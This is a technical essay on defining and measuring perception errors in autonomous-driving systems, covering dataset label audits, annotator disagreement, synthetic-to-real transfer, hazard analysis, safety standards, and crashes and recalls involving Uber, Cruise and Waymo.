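Driving datasets have to label every relevant object in an image, not just the main one as ImageNet does, and their most common fault is leaving one out. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Annotators marked every person they could find, using two different methods to reduce the chance of missing anyone. For each box, 11 people then judged whether it contained a real human, and 11 judged what the person was doing. Disputed boxes went to 11 more people per question. The probability that a box contained a pedestrian was the share who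 answered "human" multiplied by the share who answered "standing or walking".

The number of errors in KITTI depends heavily on which boxes should have had a label. KITTI's labellers marked some regions as "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled.

| Pedestrians that count | Missing from KITTI | Badly boxed | Errors as a share of errors plus original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, anywhere, probability at least 0.5 | 683 | 179 | 49% |
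| At least 25 pixels high, outside "don't care" regions, probability at least 0.5 | 228 | 156 | 30% |
| The same, but probability at least 0.8 | 97 | 109 | 19% |
| At least 40 pixels high, outside "don't care" regions, probability at least 0.8 | 42 | 87 | 13% |

The paper's summary says that at least 18 per cent of the labels were missing or inaccurate, but the strictest rule in its results gives 13 per cent. An audit of labels also needs an error specification, and some of the choices in this one are debatable. For example, if 70 per cent of people say that a box contains a human and 70 per cent say that the person is walking, the product is 0.49, so the box fails the 0.5 threshold even though a clear majority gave each answer.

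Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors to a dataset than it removes. They tried a cheaper procedure with only one question, "Is the object a pedestrian?", and it introduced several hundred errors.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, extended the work to all seven object classes used from KITTI and to three other datasets. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Under a loose rule, 22,710 objects counted as missing from the original labels, but only 961 did under a rule that required a height of 40 pixels and a probability of 0.8.

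The new labels are more complete than the original ones but still miss some objects. Experts searched 600 KITTI images for every visible object, including those in the "don't care" regions. The original labels missed 41.5 per cent of the objects, and the new ones missed 11.6 per cent. The share of objects with the wrong class hardly changed, from 3.4 per cent in the original labels to 3.5 per cent in the new ones.

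The researchers then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives their average precision on KITTI, in per cent.

| Detector | Trained on KITTI's labels | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |
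| OWL-ViT | No | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The paper describes the rankings as largely stable across its datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moves from fourth place to first. This model takes a text description of what to detect and was trained on a much wider range of images. Many of its supposed false positives were probably real objects that KITTI's labellers had skipped. The three detectors trained on KITTI had learned from the original labels to skip these objects too, and scoring against those labels did not count the omissions as errors.

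The new scores are still not a good measure of safety, because many of the added objects are small and may be too far away to matter.

Newer data have similar gaps. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a tool that ranks suspicious cases for a person to inspect. The paper reports label errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a driving dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. In one scene, the labellers had missed 24 objects for as long as they were in view, and 18 of these were among Fixy's top ten cases for each class.

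### When labellers disagree

Relabelling depends on careful people eventually agreeing. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes cases where they may not. Under a common rule, a person on a bicycle is a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground and a rider otherwise. A cyclist who puts a foot down at a red light therefore changes from rider to pedestrian, and if a parked car hides their feet, nobody can tell from the image which label is right.

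They measure the ambiguity of a box by asking several people whether it contains a human being. With n answers, of which n_yes are "yes" and n_? are "can't tell", the ambiguity is

α = 1 − (1 − n_?/n) × 2 × |n_yes/(n − n_?) − 1/2|

Suppose ten people give six "yes" answers, two "no" and two "can't tell". Eight of the ten answers are definite, and 75% of those are "yes" and 25% "no", so α = 1 − 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.6. If everyone gives the same definite answer, α is 0. If the definite answers are evenly split, or nobody gives one, α is 1.

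Schwirten and colleagues applied this measure to EuroCity Persons, a dataset of street scenes. The dataset has only one label per object, so they used a model to predict how a group of annotators would have answered. When they removed the most ambiguous people from the test set, every performance measure improved for both detectors they tested, although the detectors had not changed. People hidden behind something were overrepresented among the most ambiguous.

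Annotators can also disagree because one of them made a mistake. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) discusses an image in which four of five annotators called one road user a pedestrian and another a bicycle, while the fifth gave the opposite answers. The fifth annotator may have swapped the two. A formula based on vote counts would treat this disagreement as uncertainty about what the image shows.

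People agree less when the output goes beyond what is visible. In *PSI* (2021), 74 annotators watched traffic videos and judged, frame by frame, what pedestrians intended to do. In more than 30 per cent of cases, there was a moment when no answer had the support of even half the annotators. When a component predicts intentions, the label with the most votes may therefore be one that most annotators did not choose. If an analyst counts every departure from that label as an error, the error rate partly reflects how the annotators voted.

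### Whether failures in synthetic scenes recur on real images

No vote is needed when a simulator supplies the ground truth, but errors on generated images may not carry over to real ones. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* by changing only part of each photograph. They took 179 images of real objects lying on roads, used an image generator to replace each object with various unusual ones, and discarded the images where the replacement failed, which left 3,539 altered images.

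The results below are calculated from the paper's counts of detected and missed objects. Every detector except Faster R-CNN needs a text prompt, which was "object on the street" for YOLO-World and "object" for the other three.

| Detector | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 14% | 16% |
| OmDet | 15% | 25% |
| MDETR | 21% | 38% |
| YOLO-World | 26% | 49% |
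| Faster R-CNN | 79% | 38% |

The generated objects give a good estimate of the miss rate on real objects for Grounding DINO but dangerously underestimate it for Faster R-CNN. They also reverse the order of the last two detectors, so an engineer who used the generated images to choose between those two would pick the one that misses three times as many real objects.

The generated images were better at predicting which scenes would produce misses. Mütze and colleagues counted the misses in each scene and found correlations of 0.44 to 0.61 between the real images and several generated versions. Misses on generated objects therefore account for about 19 to 37 per cent of the variation between scenes in misses on real ones. This is enough to help engineers decide where to collect more real data, but not enough to replace that data. The correlation may also depend heavily on the method, because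 each generated picture keeps the original road, light and background, none of which a fully simulated street would share with a real photograph.

A network can also give the same output on a real image and its synthetic copy for different reasons. It might find the road from the lane markings in one and from the colour of the sky in the other. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 96 pairs, each made up of a KITTI image and its generated counterpart. For each image, a program made the smallest change it could find that shifted the network's output by a set amount, and recorded which pixels it had changed. The study then compared the changed pixels across each pair.

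Agreement between the outputs was almost uncorrelated with agreement between the maps. On a further 60 pairs, from scenes outside the image generators' training data, the rank correlations for the three networks tested were −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02, none distinguishable from zero. Noise in the maps may partly explain this, since a different way of finding the decisive pixels ranked the generators differently for two of the three networks. Safaei and colleagues also planted a known difference, which their method detected and output agreement missed, so the maps are not only noise.

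Their results also show the more basic problem that a network's outputs for a real image and its synthetic copy often did not match. With the standard generator, the drivable areas the network found in the two images had an average intersection over union of only 0.38.

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) proposes a less demanding test. A synthetic image is faithful if the network's outputs on it and on a real image of the same scenario raise the same safety concerns. For example, the synthetic image passes if the network misses the pedestrian in front of the car in both images. A blurred outline on a pedestrian 200 metres away doesn't matter at low speed. The test is sensible, but engineers must first decide which errors are safety concerns, so they need a hazard-based definition before they can use the test to check a simulator-based one.

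*Exiting the Simulation* (2022) repeats two questions from earlier work about testing in simulation: how perception on rendered scenes relates to perception on natural ones, and how the effects of the controller's actions in the simulator compare with those in the real world. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), researchers drove a small model car both in a simulator and on a physical track, and some failures of its neural networks appeared only on the track. A search in simulation can therefore find no crash and still miss real failures, however many scenes it tries.

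### Looking for hazards that nobody listed

A hazard-based definition treats a misperception as harmless if it fits none of the listed hazards, so an incomplete list can cause dangerous misperceptions to be classed as harmless. Safety engineers have long used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to make such lists depend less on what people happen to think of. In a chemical plant, they combine properties of the flow through each pipe, such as pressure, with guide words such as "more" and "less". For each combination, they ask what could cause that deviation and what would follow.

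Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, adapt the method to learned perception. For the emergency brake, an analysis of the statement "there is a pedestrian ahead" could begin like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The component does not report the pedestrian | Dark clothes at night |
| More | It reports two pedestrians | A reflection in a shop window |
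| Part of | It reports only the upper body | A parked car hides the legs |
| Other than | It reports a cyclist | The person is pushing a bicycle |
| Late | It reports the pedestrian after a delay | An overloaded processor |

The analysts then decide which deviations could contribute to a crash. Molloy and McDermid call the result a hazardous internal system state, in which the system's model of the world differs "significantly" from reality. They include "significantly" because every model lags slightly behind the world and sensors have limited precision. The guide words help analysts find types of deviation, but the analysts still have to decide how large a deviation must be to count as significant. For a lane or a runway, they can use the controller-tolerance calculations described earlier to set that threshold.

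CV-HAZOP, the checklist that Hu and colleagues used to choose their image alterations, is a ready-made analysis of this kind. Zendel and colleagues published it in 2015. They divided computer vision into the light, the medium it travels through, the objects, the camera and the algorithm, and applied guide words to the properties of each. This produced a public list of more than 900 hazards, and they then counted how many of these were present in existing test datasets, including KITTI. Checking a test set against the list can reveal that it contains no reflections in wet roads, for example, but not whether the list itself is complete.

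No external authority judges whether the list of hazards is complete. Molloy and McDermid describe identifying hazards as a creative process, and in practice the analysts stop when the guide words produce nothing new. Having two teams work separately would provide a partial check. If one finds 60 hazards, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The teams have found 80 between them, so about 20 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams overlook hazards independently. Engineers with similar training probably overlook the same ones, which would make the true total higher.

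ISCaP proposes simulating random drives, which can also expose a missing hazard, but only one that the simulator can produce. Limits taken from human performance are similarly restricted, since those measured on ImageNet did not transfer to CIFAR-10.

A hazard analysis can correctly identify every danger a vehicle poses without determining what its camera-based perception component must do. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) compares a factory robot with a car. The robot must not hit people, so engineers can require it to stop whenever a laser measures an obstacle within its braking distance. A car that stopped for every object its laser detected would be almost unusable. It has to stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, so it has to tell them apart, which it cannot do from a laser distance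 alone.

### What standards ask for as evidence

Safety standards require developers to justify their requirements. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe how this works under ISO 21448. Developers choose a criterion for acceptable risk, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, or reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They then derive measurable targets for each class of scenario and test these in simulation, on a track or on the road. These tests show how the function behaves in its surroundings, so they support a component-level error definition only if the developers can also show how the component's errors affect the targets.

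Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how an error can be overlooked entirely, using the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If perception wrongly reports that the road is suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. An analysis under ISO 26262 gave this function the lowest rating, below class A, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needs further examination because it could cause severe injury and is not always easy to control. The example shows that a low rating is no reason to leave perception errors undefined. It does not show how great the danger is, because the researchers assume, "for the purposes of this discussion", that the risk exceeds the acceptable level.

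Other guidance addresses either the component or the finished product. ISO/PAS 8800 complements both ISO standards for risks that can be traced to a learned model's behaviour. AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning that the University of York published in 2021, separates validating the component's safety requirements from verifying that the trained model meets them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and calls for developers to keep monitoring indicators that could show one of the case's claims to be false. For perception, such an indicator might be how often per thousand miles an object first appears within the braking distance. A sudden rise would suggest that either the component or the assumptions behind its error definition had failed.

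### Crashes and recalls

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the road when she was walking across it.

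A frame-by-frame comparison with labels would have counted the wrong classes as errors, since a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian under the rule that Schwirten and colleagues describe. But a benchmark would have scored these frames like any other confusion of classes, and the score would not have reflected the loss of the pedestrian's history, because each label covers only one frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues, with this crash in mind, wrote a rule that requires an object to keep its class, and the changes in class would have violated it. Engineers could also require the estimated motion to be right whatever the class.

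The crash also suggests that detecting obstacles is not enough to avoid collisions. The system detected an obstacle, but to brake in time it had to determine that the obstacle was moving into its path.

Perception was only part of the failure. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the system did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the human operator was looking at a phone instead of monitoring the road. No definition of a perception error would have covered the braking delay or the operator's inattention.

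In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. An investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, found that the system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The system was designed to leave the lane after a side impact. The woman's legs were still in view of one of the robotaxi's cameras, but the software did not keep track of her.

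A benchmark could have counted the second of these failures if a labeller had drawn a box around a pair of legs beside the car. It could not have counted the first, because driving benchmarks have no label for the type of collision. A hazard analysis was the most likely way to find the first failure in advance, because an analyst who applied the guide word "other than" to the collision report would have had to ask what the car does after mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact. The car pulled over because a planning rule responded to the wrong report as designed. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 vehicles and changed how they respond after a crash.

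Waymo's June 2024 recall concerned an error in an output that most datasets do not label. One of its vehicles had driven into a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. According to the recall report, such a collision was possible when the perception system gave a pole in the vehicle's path a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. A detector could have drawn a perfect box around the pole and passed every test based on boxes, but the planner acted on the score. Comparing the planner's decision given the reported score with its decision given the correct score would have revealed the error, provided someone had defined the correct score for a pole.

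A recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software made them more likely to hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The public description does not identify which part of the software was at fault, so it would be wrong to count these collisions as perception errors. If perception did miss the chains, a label-based test would have caught the error only with chains in its class list. A bounding box also describes a chain poorly, because most of the area inside the box is empty. A system-level rule against hitting anything would have caught the failure without needing a box.

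The distinction matters for another Waymo recall, issued in February 2024 after two vehicles hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed at an angle. Waymo attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the truck would move. The perception component may have reported the truck's position and orientation correctly in every frame. If so, better labels or a stricter tolerance on position would not have prevented the crashes.

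## The risks of judging a component only on easily labelled inputs

An input is easily labelled if nobody disputes its correct output, as with a daylight photograph of one car on an empty road. It is also easily labelled if a program can read the correct output off from how it made the input, as with a simulated picture in which the program placed a car. Researchers often test only on such inputs, as Dreossi and colleagues did in the braking study. Competitions and driving benchmarks apply a similar restriction to real photographs, with written rules about which objects are clear enough to score.

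### Rules that leave out unclear inputs

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which one team submits an image classifier and other teams try to fool it with any picture. The classifier answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains, and one confident mistake on a valid picture defeats it. A picture is valid only if at least three labellers all say it definitely contains one of the two objects and definitely not the other. The object must also fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off at the edge, and must not be a toy or a drawing.

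A driving camera would almost never produce a valid picture under such rules. Images in CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for European street scenes, are 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high, so a pedestrian as tall as the image would have to be equally wide to fill half of it. Requiring every labeller to be certain also makes the test easier as the number of labellers grows, because fewer difficult pictures qualify. If each labeller is certain about a picture with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, three labellers are all certain 73 per cent of the time, but ten only 35 per cent.

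Driving benchmarks have looser limits. KITTI sorts its labelled objects into three difficulty levels, defined on its benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*.

| Level | Minimum height of the box | Visibility | Largest share cut off by the image edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

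KITTI ranks detectors by their results at the moderate level. A reported box does not count as a false positive if it lies in a "don't care" region or is below the minimum height. People failed to recognise about 2 per cent of the boxes at the hard level, so the organisers publish those results only for reference.

Waymo grades the difficulty of objects by how many lidar points fall inside their boxes. According to Waymo's *3D Detection*, an object with more than five points is level 1 unless it is marked level 2 in the released data, and an object with one to five points is level 2. Waymo does not score objects with no points. It ranks detectors on both levels together, so its ranking includes more of the difficult objects than KITTI's does. For detectors that use only cameras, Waymo's *3D Camera Only Detection* ignores every object with no points from the top lidar. The cameras sit beside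 that lidar, so an object it cannot detect is probably hidden from them too.

Benchmarks can also exclude objects because of their posture, surroundings or rarity. EuroCity Persons ignores people who are sitting, lying or behind glass, as well as people too small or too crowded together for labellers to draw separate boxes. *nuScenes* merged similar classes and then dropped every class with fewer than 10,000 annotations, so a detector can miss wheelchairs there without penalty.

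Benchmarks can go beyond these limits with current technology. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* scores 26 categories at distances of up to 150 metres, and its definition of a pedestrian includes people who are sitting or prone.

### Why researchers prefer clear inputs

If a network reports an empty road in a daylight photograph of a car, its developers cannot blame the label or call the picture ambiguous. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a team loses its chance of the prize after a single mistake, so defenders may appeal against a picture they find unclear. Easily labelled inputs also help in ordinary testing, because labelling mistakes can outnumber a good component's errors. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and the component errs on 0.1 per cent of images, about ten in eleven disagreements between the component and the labels will be due to wrong labels.

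Clear inputs can also disprove a claim that allows no exceptions. If a component is claimed to detect every fully visible car within 30 metres, one daylight picture in which it misses such a car refutes the claim. A single miss does not refute a claim about a rate, because a component that misses one car in 10,000 still has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one miss in 1,000 tests. A miss also does not prove that the vehicle is unsafe, since some of the misses in the braking study were harmless.

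### What a low error rate on clear inputs supports

When Dreossi and colleagues define the error rate, they state that a low rate implies good predictions on the test set. It implies nothing about images that the test set leaves out. Suppose that 95 per cent of a component's inputs are easy to label and that it is wrong on 0.1 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent are hard, and it is wrong on 20 per cent of those. Its overall error rate is then

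0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.095%

If a component errs on 0.1 per cent of easy inputs and 20 per cent of hard ones, and a twentieth of all inputs are hard, its overall error rate is about 1.1 per cent. This is eleven times the rate on easy inputs, and the hard inputs produce 91 per cent of the errors. A team that tests only easy inputs will keep measuring about 0.1 per cent, however many it collects.

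The overall error rate also depends on where and when the vehicle drives. If hard inputs make up 30 per cent of what the camera records on winter evenings, the same component has an error rate of 6.07 per cent on those evenings. The share of hard images in a dataset can be used to calculate the overall rate only if the dataset has the same mixture of conditions as the driving.

So far the example has assumed that somebody knows the figure of 20 per cent. If nobody can label the hard inputs, the component might be right on all of them or wrong on all of them, and the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.095 and 5.095 per cent. In general, if a is the error rate on the labelled inputs and h is the share of inputs without a label,

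(1 − h) × a ≤ overall error rate ≤ (1 − h) × a + h

The gap between the two limits is always h, the unlabelled share. Testing more easy images improves the estimate of a but does not narrow the gap. To guarantee an overall rate below 1 per cent in this example, engineers would have to reduce the unlabelled share from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The earlier hazard budget allowed a misperception rate of 10⁻⁵. Even a perfect score on the labelled inputs could not establish a rate that low if more than one input in 100,000 lacked a label.

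The limits are valid only if each hard input has a correct output, even though the labellers could not find it. A dark shape at the roadside has one, because it either is a pedestrian or is not. But the labelling instructions may not specify whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. In such cases, neither answer can be counted as an error.

### Hard inputs and dangerous situations

The calculation is worrying because the exclusion rules remove people who are in danger, along with some hard inputs that are harmless. A tiny figure on a distant pavement, for example, is difficult to label, but the vehicle can usually ignore it.

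EuroCity Persons treats people who are lying down as regions to ignore, so a detector that never finds them loses no points. That is understandable for a benchmark about walking people, but it would be a bad way to test a detector used to decide whether a car may move off after a collision. In the Cruise accident, the pedestrian was lying on the road when the robotaxi dragged her.

Partly hidden pedestrians are another example, since a person who steps out from behind a parked van is hard to see just when the car needs to brake. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) examines the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, which researchers usually use to compare detectors and which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels high and at least 65 per cent visible. In one of the paper's images, a group is crossing directly in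 front of the car, and the subset leaves out the person nearest the car. Someone that close is far taller than 50 pixels, so the person must have been left out for being less than 65 per cent visible.

The usual score for these detectors is the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine confidence thresholds chosen to allow between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image. F2DNet, the best detector that Feifel and colleagues list, has a rate of 8.7 per cent on the reasonable subset and 32.6 per cent on pedestrians less than 65 per cent visible. The leading detector in the first EuroCity Persons results table has a rate of 4.2 per cent on reasonable cases, 21.6 per cent on occluded people and 13.9 per cent on everyone scored.

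A minimum height in pixels sets a maximum distance, which may be too short at higher speeds. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall is 40 pixels high at 31 metres and 25 pixels high at 49 metres. Feifel and colleagues calculate the distance at which a car must react as

d = 2 + 4 + v²/(2μg) + v × t

The 2 metres are a safety margin, the 4 metres are the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car, v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient, g the acceleration due to gravity, and t the processing time. With μ = 0.3, which describes a slippery road, and t = 0.4 seconds, the result is about 22 metres at 30 km/h and about 60 metres at 60 km/h. On dry asphalt the distance would be about half as long. At 60 metres, KITTI does not score pedestrians of that height even at its hard level, so it omits pedestrians that a car travelling at 60 km/h on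 a slippery road would have to react to.

Feifel and colleagues propose using danger to choose which pedestrians to score instead. They use pixel-by-pixel labels to separate clearly visible people from those hidden by objects, by a crowd or by both. They count a clearly visible person as "foreground" if the person's box is at least 190 pixels high, the height of an adult's box at 22 metres.

This is an improvement, but the foreground category also has gaps. A child 1.1 metres tall is only about 123 pixels high at 22 metres and does not reach 190 pixels until the car is about 14 metres away. A person half hidden by a van 10 metres ahead is also excluded, because the category includes only clearly visible people. The method still scores that person, but in the same category as people hidden behind objects much further away.

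### Selecting images by how many labellers agree

The effect of choosing clear images is easiest to measure when researchers build several test sets from the same source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet. The networks they tested are now old, but the experiment still shows how much the selection rule matters.

Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, the source of ImageNet's own images, and followed the original instructions as closely as they could. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class, such as a particular breed of dog. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it. The researchers then built three test sets with ten photographs per class, reviewed them by hand and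 removed incorrect images.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of ImageNet's own images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The same networks' average accuracy varied by about 14 percentage points depending only on how strongly labellers had to agree. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and best convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and similar early models. A developer could make an unchanged network look several years more advanced by requiring stronger agreement. Recht and colleagues add that they could have built an even harder test set from correctly labelled images that, on average, more than half of the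 workers selected.

Part of the 11.8-point drop may come from noise in the selection frequencies. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that ImageNet's creators kept only images with high selection frequencies, so if a new group of workers gives one of these images a low frequency, that figure is probably an underestimate. A new photograph has not passed that filter, so it may be less clear than an ImageNet image with the same measured frequency. The set meant to match ImageNet could therefore have been harder than its average selection frequency of 0.73 suggests. This weakens the comparison with the original test, but it does not account for the steady rise in accuracy across the three new sets.

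Agreement among people only imperfectly predicts which inputs are easy for a network. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* reports that ResNet-50 is generally, but not always, more accurate on classes with higher selection frequencies. One possible reason is that people readily confirm that a photograph contains a guitar even if it also contains a singer and a microphone, while a network that can give only one answer may label one of the other objects. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the original images and on the new images that were hardest for the networks. Developers therefore cannot assume that every input that is hard for a network is also unrecognisable to people.

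### How the scored inputs shape the component

Developers improve what they measure, so the choice of test images also affects which component ends up in the vehicle. The ImageNet replication is somewhat reassuring here. The networks ranked in nearly the same order on the new images, and each percentage point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, so researchers had apparently not just tuned their networks to the old test images.

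In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the existing images with a more careful procedure. The gains of recent networks were substantially smaller when measured against the new labels, a less reassuring result than that of Recht and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because Recht and colleagues repeated the original labelling procedure on new images. A network that had learned the peculiarities of that procedure would have kept its advantage on those images but lost it under Beyer and colleagues' labels.

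Ranking pedestrian detectors on clearer cases can favour the wrong one. Feifel and colleagues list the miss rates below, in per cent, for CityPersons.

| Detector | Reasonable subset | Heavily occluded pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| F2DNet | 8.7 | 32.6 |
| APD | 8.8 | 46.6 |
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 43.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 9.2 | 36.9 |
| CSP | 11.0 | 49.3 |

An engineer who chose between APD and Cascade R-CNN by the usual score would pick APD, gaining 0.4 points on reasonable cases and losing almost 10 on occluded ones. Two models are even closer in KITTI's car ranking, where MVRA + I-FRCNN+ is one place above SVFMamba, with an average precision of 94.98 per cent against 94.97 at the moderate level. At the hard level, MVRA + I-FRCNN+ scores 82.52 per cent and SVFMamba scores 92.24.

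Distance can have the same effect. A project page from Carnegie Mellon University compares a lidar detector with a camera detector on nuScenes. For distant objects, the camera detector's boxes look better when plotted, yet the standard evaluation gives it low scores between 50 and 80 metres. The researchers suspect that the evaluation allows too little distance error at that range. Their evidence comes partly from looking at examples, but an engineer who relied on the standard score alone might have discarded a detector that could give useful early warnings.

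Judging a component only on easily labelled inputs also affects training. Developers save copies of a network as it trains and keep the one that scores best. Feifel and colleagues kept the copy with the lowest miss rate on the reasonable subset, although their own paper argues that this subset leaves out people in danger. Another copy might have done better on their foreground category, which they did not use to choose between copies.

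Exclusion can happen even earlier, when software loads the labels. MMDetection3D's *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.nuscenes_dataset*, part of an open-source toolbox for building detectors, removes every labelled box that contains no lidar points. A network trained on the remaining boxes is never taught to report such objects, and reporting one counts as a mistake. The detectors described in the previous section, which had learned KITTI's omissions, show how well networks can learn to leave out objects in this way.

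### The labeller's eyesight as an upper limit

A perception component may detect things that its labellers missed, and the usual scoring rules count these detections as false positives. *Towards more reliable evaluation in pedestrian detection by rethinking "ignore regions"* (Gang Li, 2024) reports that the traditional evaluation of detectors in crowds produces many such misleading false positives, in which the predicted box covers a real but occluded pedestrian. Developers who raise the confidence threshold to remove these supposed errors would make the component worse at finding hidden people.

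KITTI's organisers also treat human recognition as a limit. They state that recall at the hard level cannot exceed 98 per cent because people did not recognise about 2 per cent of the boxes. This limit holds only for detectors that recognise objects no better than people do. The unrecognised boxes are in the ground truth, presumably because the labellers also had lidar data, and a good enough detector could find some of them.

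Comparisons with human performance can also make a problem seem closer to solved than it is. Hasan and colleagues (2020) plot pedestrian detectors' progress over the years on the "reasonable" subsets of three datasets, which include only pedestrians that are large and visible enough. A dotted line marks human performance on one of the datasets, Caltech. A detector that reached the line would match people only on the pedestrians in that subset. They also tested detectors on a different dataset from the one used for training, a useful check on whether progress carries over to unfamiliar streets.

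Hu and colleagues intend human performance as a minimum, but in practice their method also favours changes that are easy to measure. They judged 45 of 50 image alterations relevant to safety, removed 14 that could not be varied continuously, and tested eight of the remaining 31, one for each kind of hazard. These steps are sensible for an experiment with a limited budget, but the 14 alterations were excluded because of how they work, not because they are less dangerous.

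### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can keep pictures that people disagree about by recording all the answers. If seven of ten people say a box contains a pedestrian, the label becomes 0.7 instead of "yes". Researchers can then compare this soft label with the component's confidence, for example by squaring the difference. A confidence of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.01, and a confidence of 0.99 gives 0.084.

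This takes a lot of labelling. With ten people, the 95 per cent margin of error around a proportion of 0.7 is about 28 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 80 people per box. Schwirten and colleagues avoided this labelling by having a model predict the answers, but the model's mistakes become part of the standard.

Soft labels are reasonable when people disagree about whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. They are less suitable when people disagree about a dark shape that really is a pedestrian. The correct answer is then "yes", and a component that assigns it a probability of 99 per cent should not receive a larger penalty than one that assigns it a lower probability.

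Other sensors and later frames can settle questions of fact, such as whether a dark shape in the distance is a pedestrian. If a shape at 60 metres turns out to be a pedestrian at 20 metres, a labeller can go back and label the person in every earlier frame. This requires recorded sequences with synchronised sensors, which collections of single photographs lack. Developers also have to decide whether to count it as an error when a camera-based component misses a person its camera could not show.

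Using another sensor to remove labels is also risky. Waymo's rule for camera detectors excludes objects without points from the top lidar because they are probably hidden. A distant pedestrian in a dark coat might return no laser points but still be visible to the camera, and the rule would exclude them too. Developers can reduce this risk by using each sensor to add objects to the ground truth and having a person check the images before removing any objects.

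An "unknown" output lets a component abstain instead of guessing. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a classifier may abstain on any picture an attacker submits, but on no more than 20 per cent of a separate set of ordinary pictures. The limit prevents a classifier from winning by never answering. It does not restrict which pictures the classifier abstains on, so a pedestrian detector under a similar rule could abstain on every wheelchair user and still pass.

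Abstaining carries no further penalty in the contest, but a car still has to act when its perception component abstains. Suppose the component in the numerical example answers "unknown" on all the hard inputs. Only 0.095 per cent of its outputs are then wrong, but at ten frames a second it reports "unknown" once every two seconds on average. If the controller brakes each time, the car is barely usable, and if it drives on, the effect is the same as a miss. An error specification therefore has to score "unknown" by how the controller responds to it. An object detector that overlooks a pedestrian also has no box for that pedestrian to mark as uncertain, so it would have to report uncertainty about areas of the road instead.

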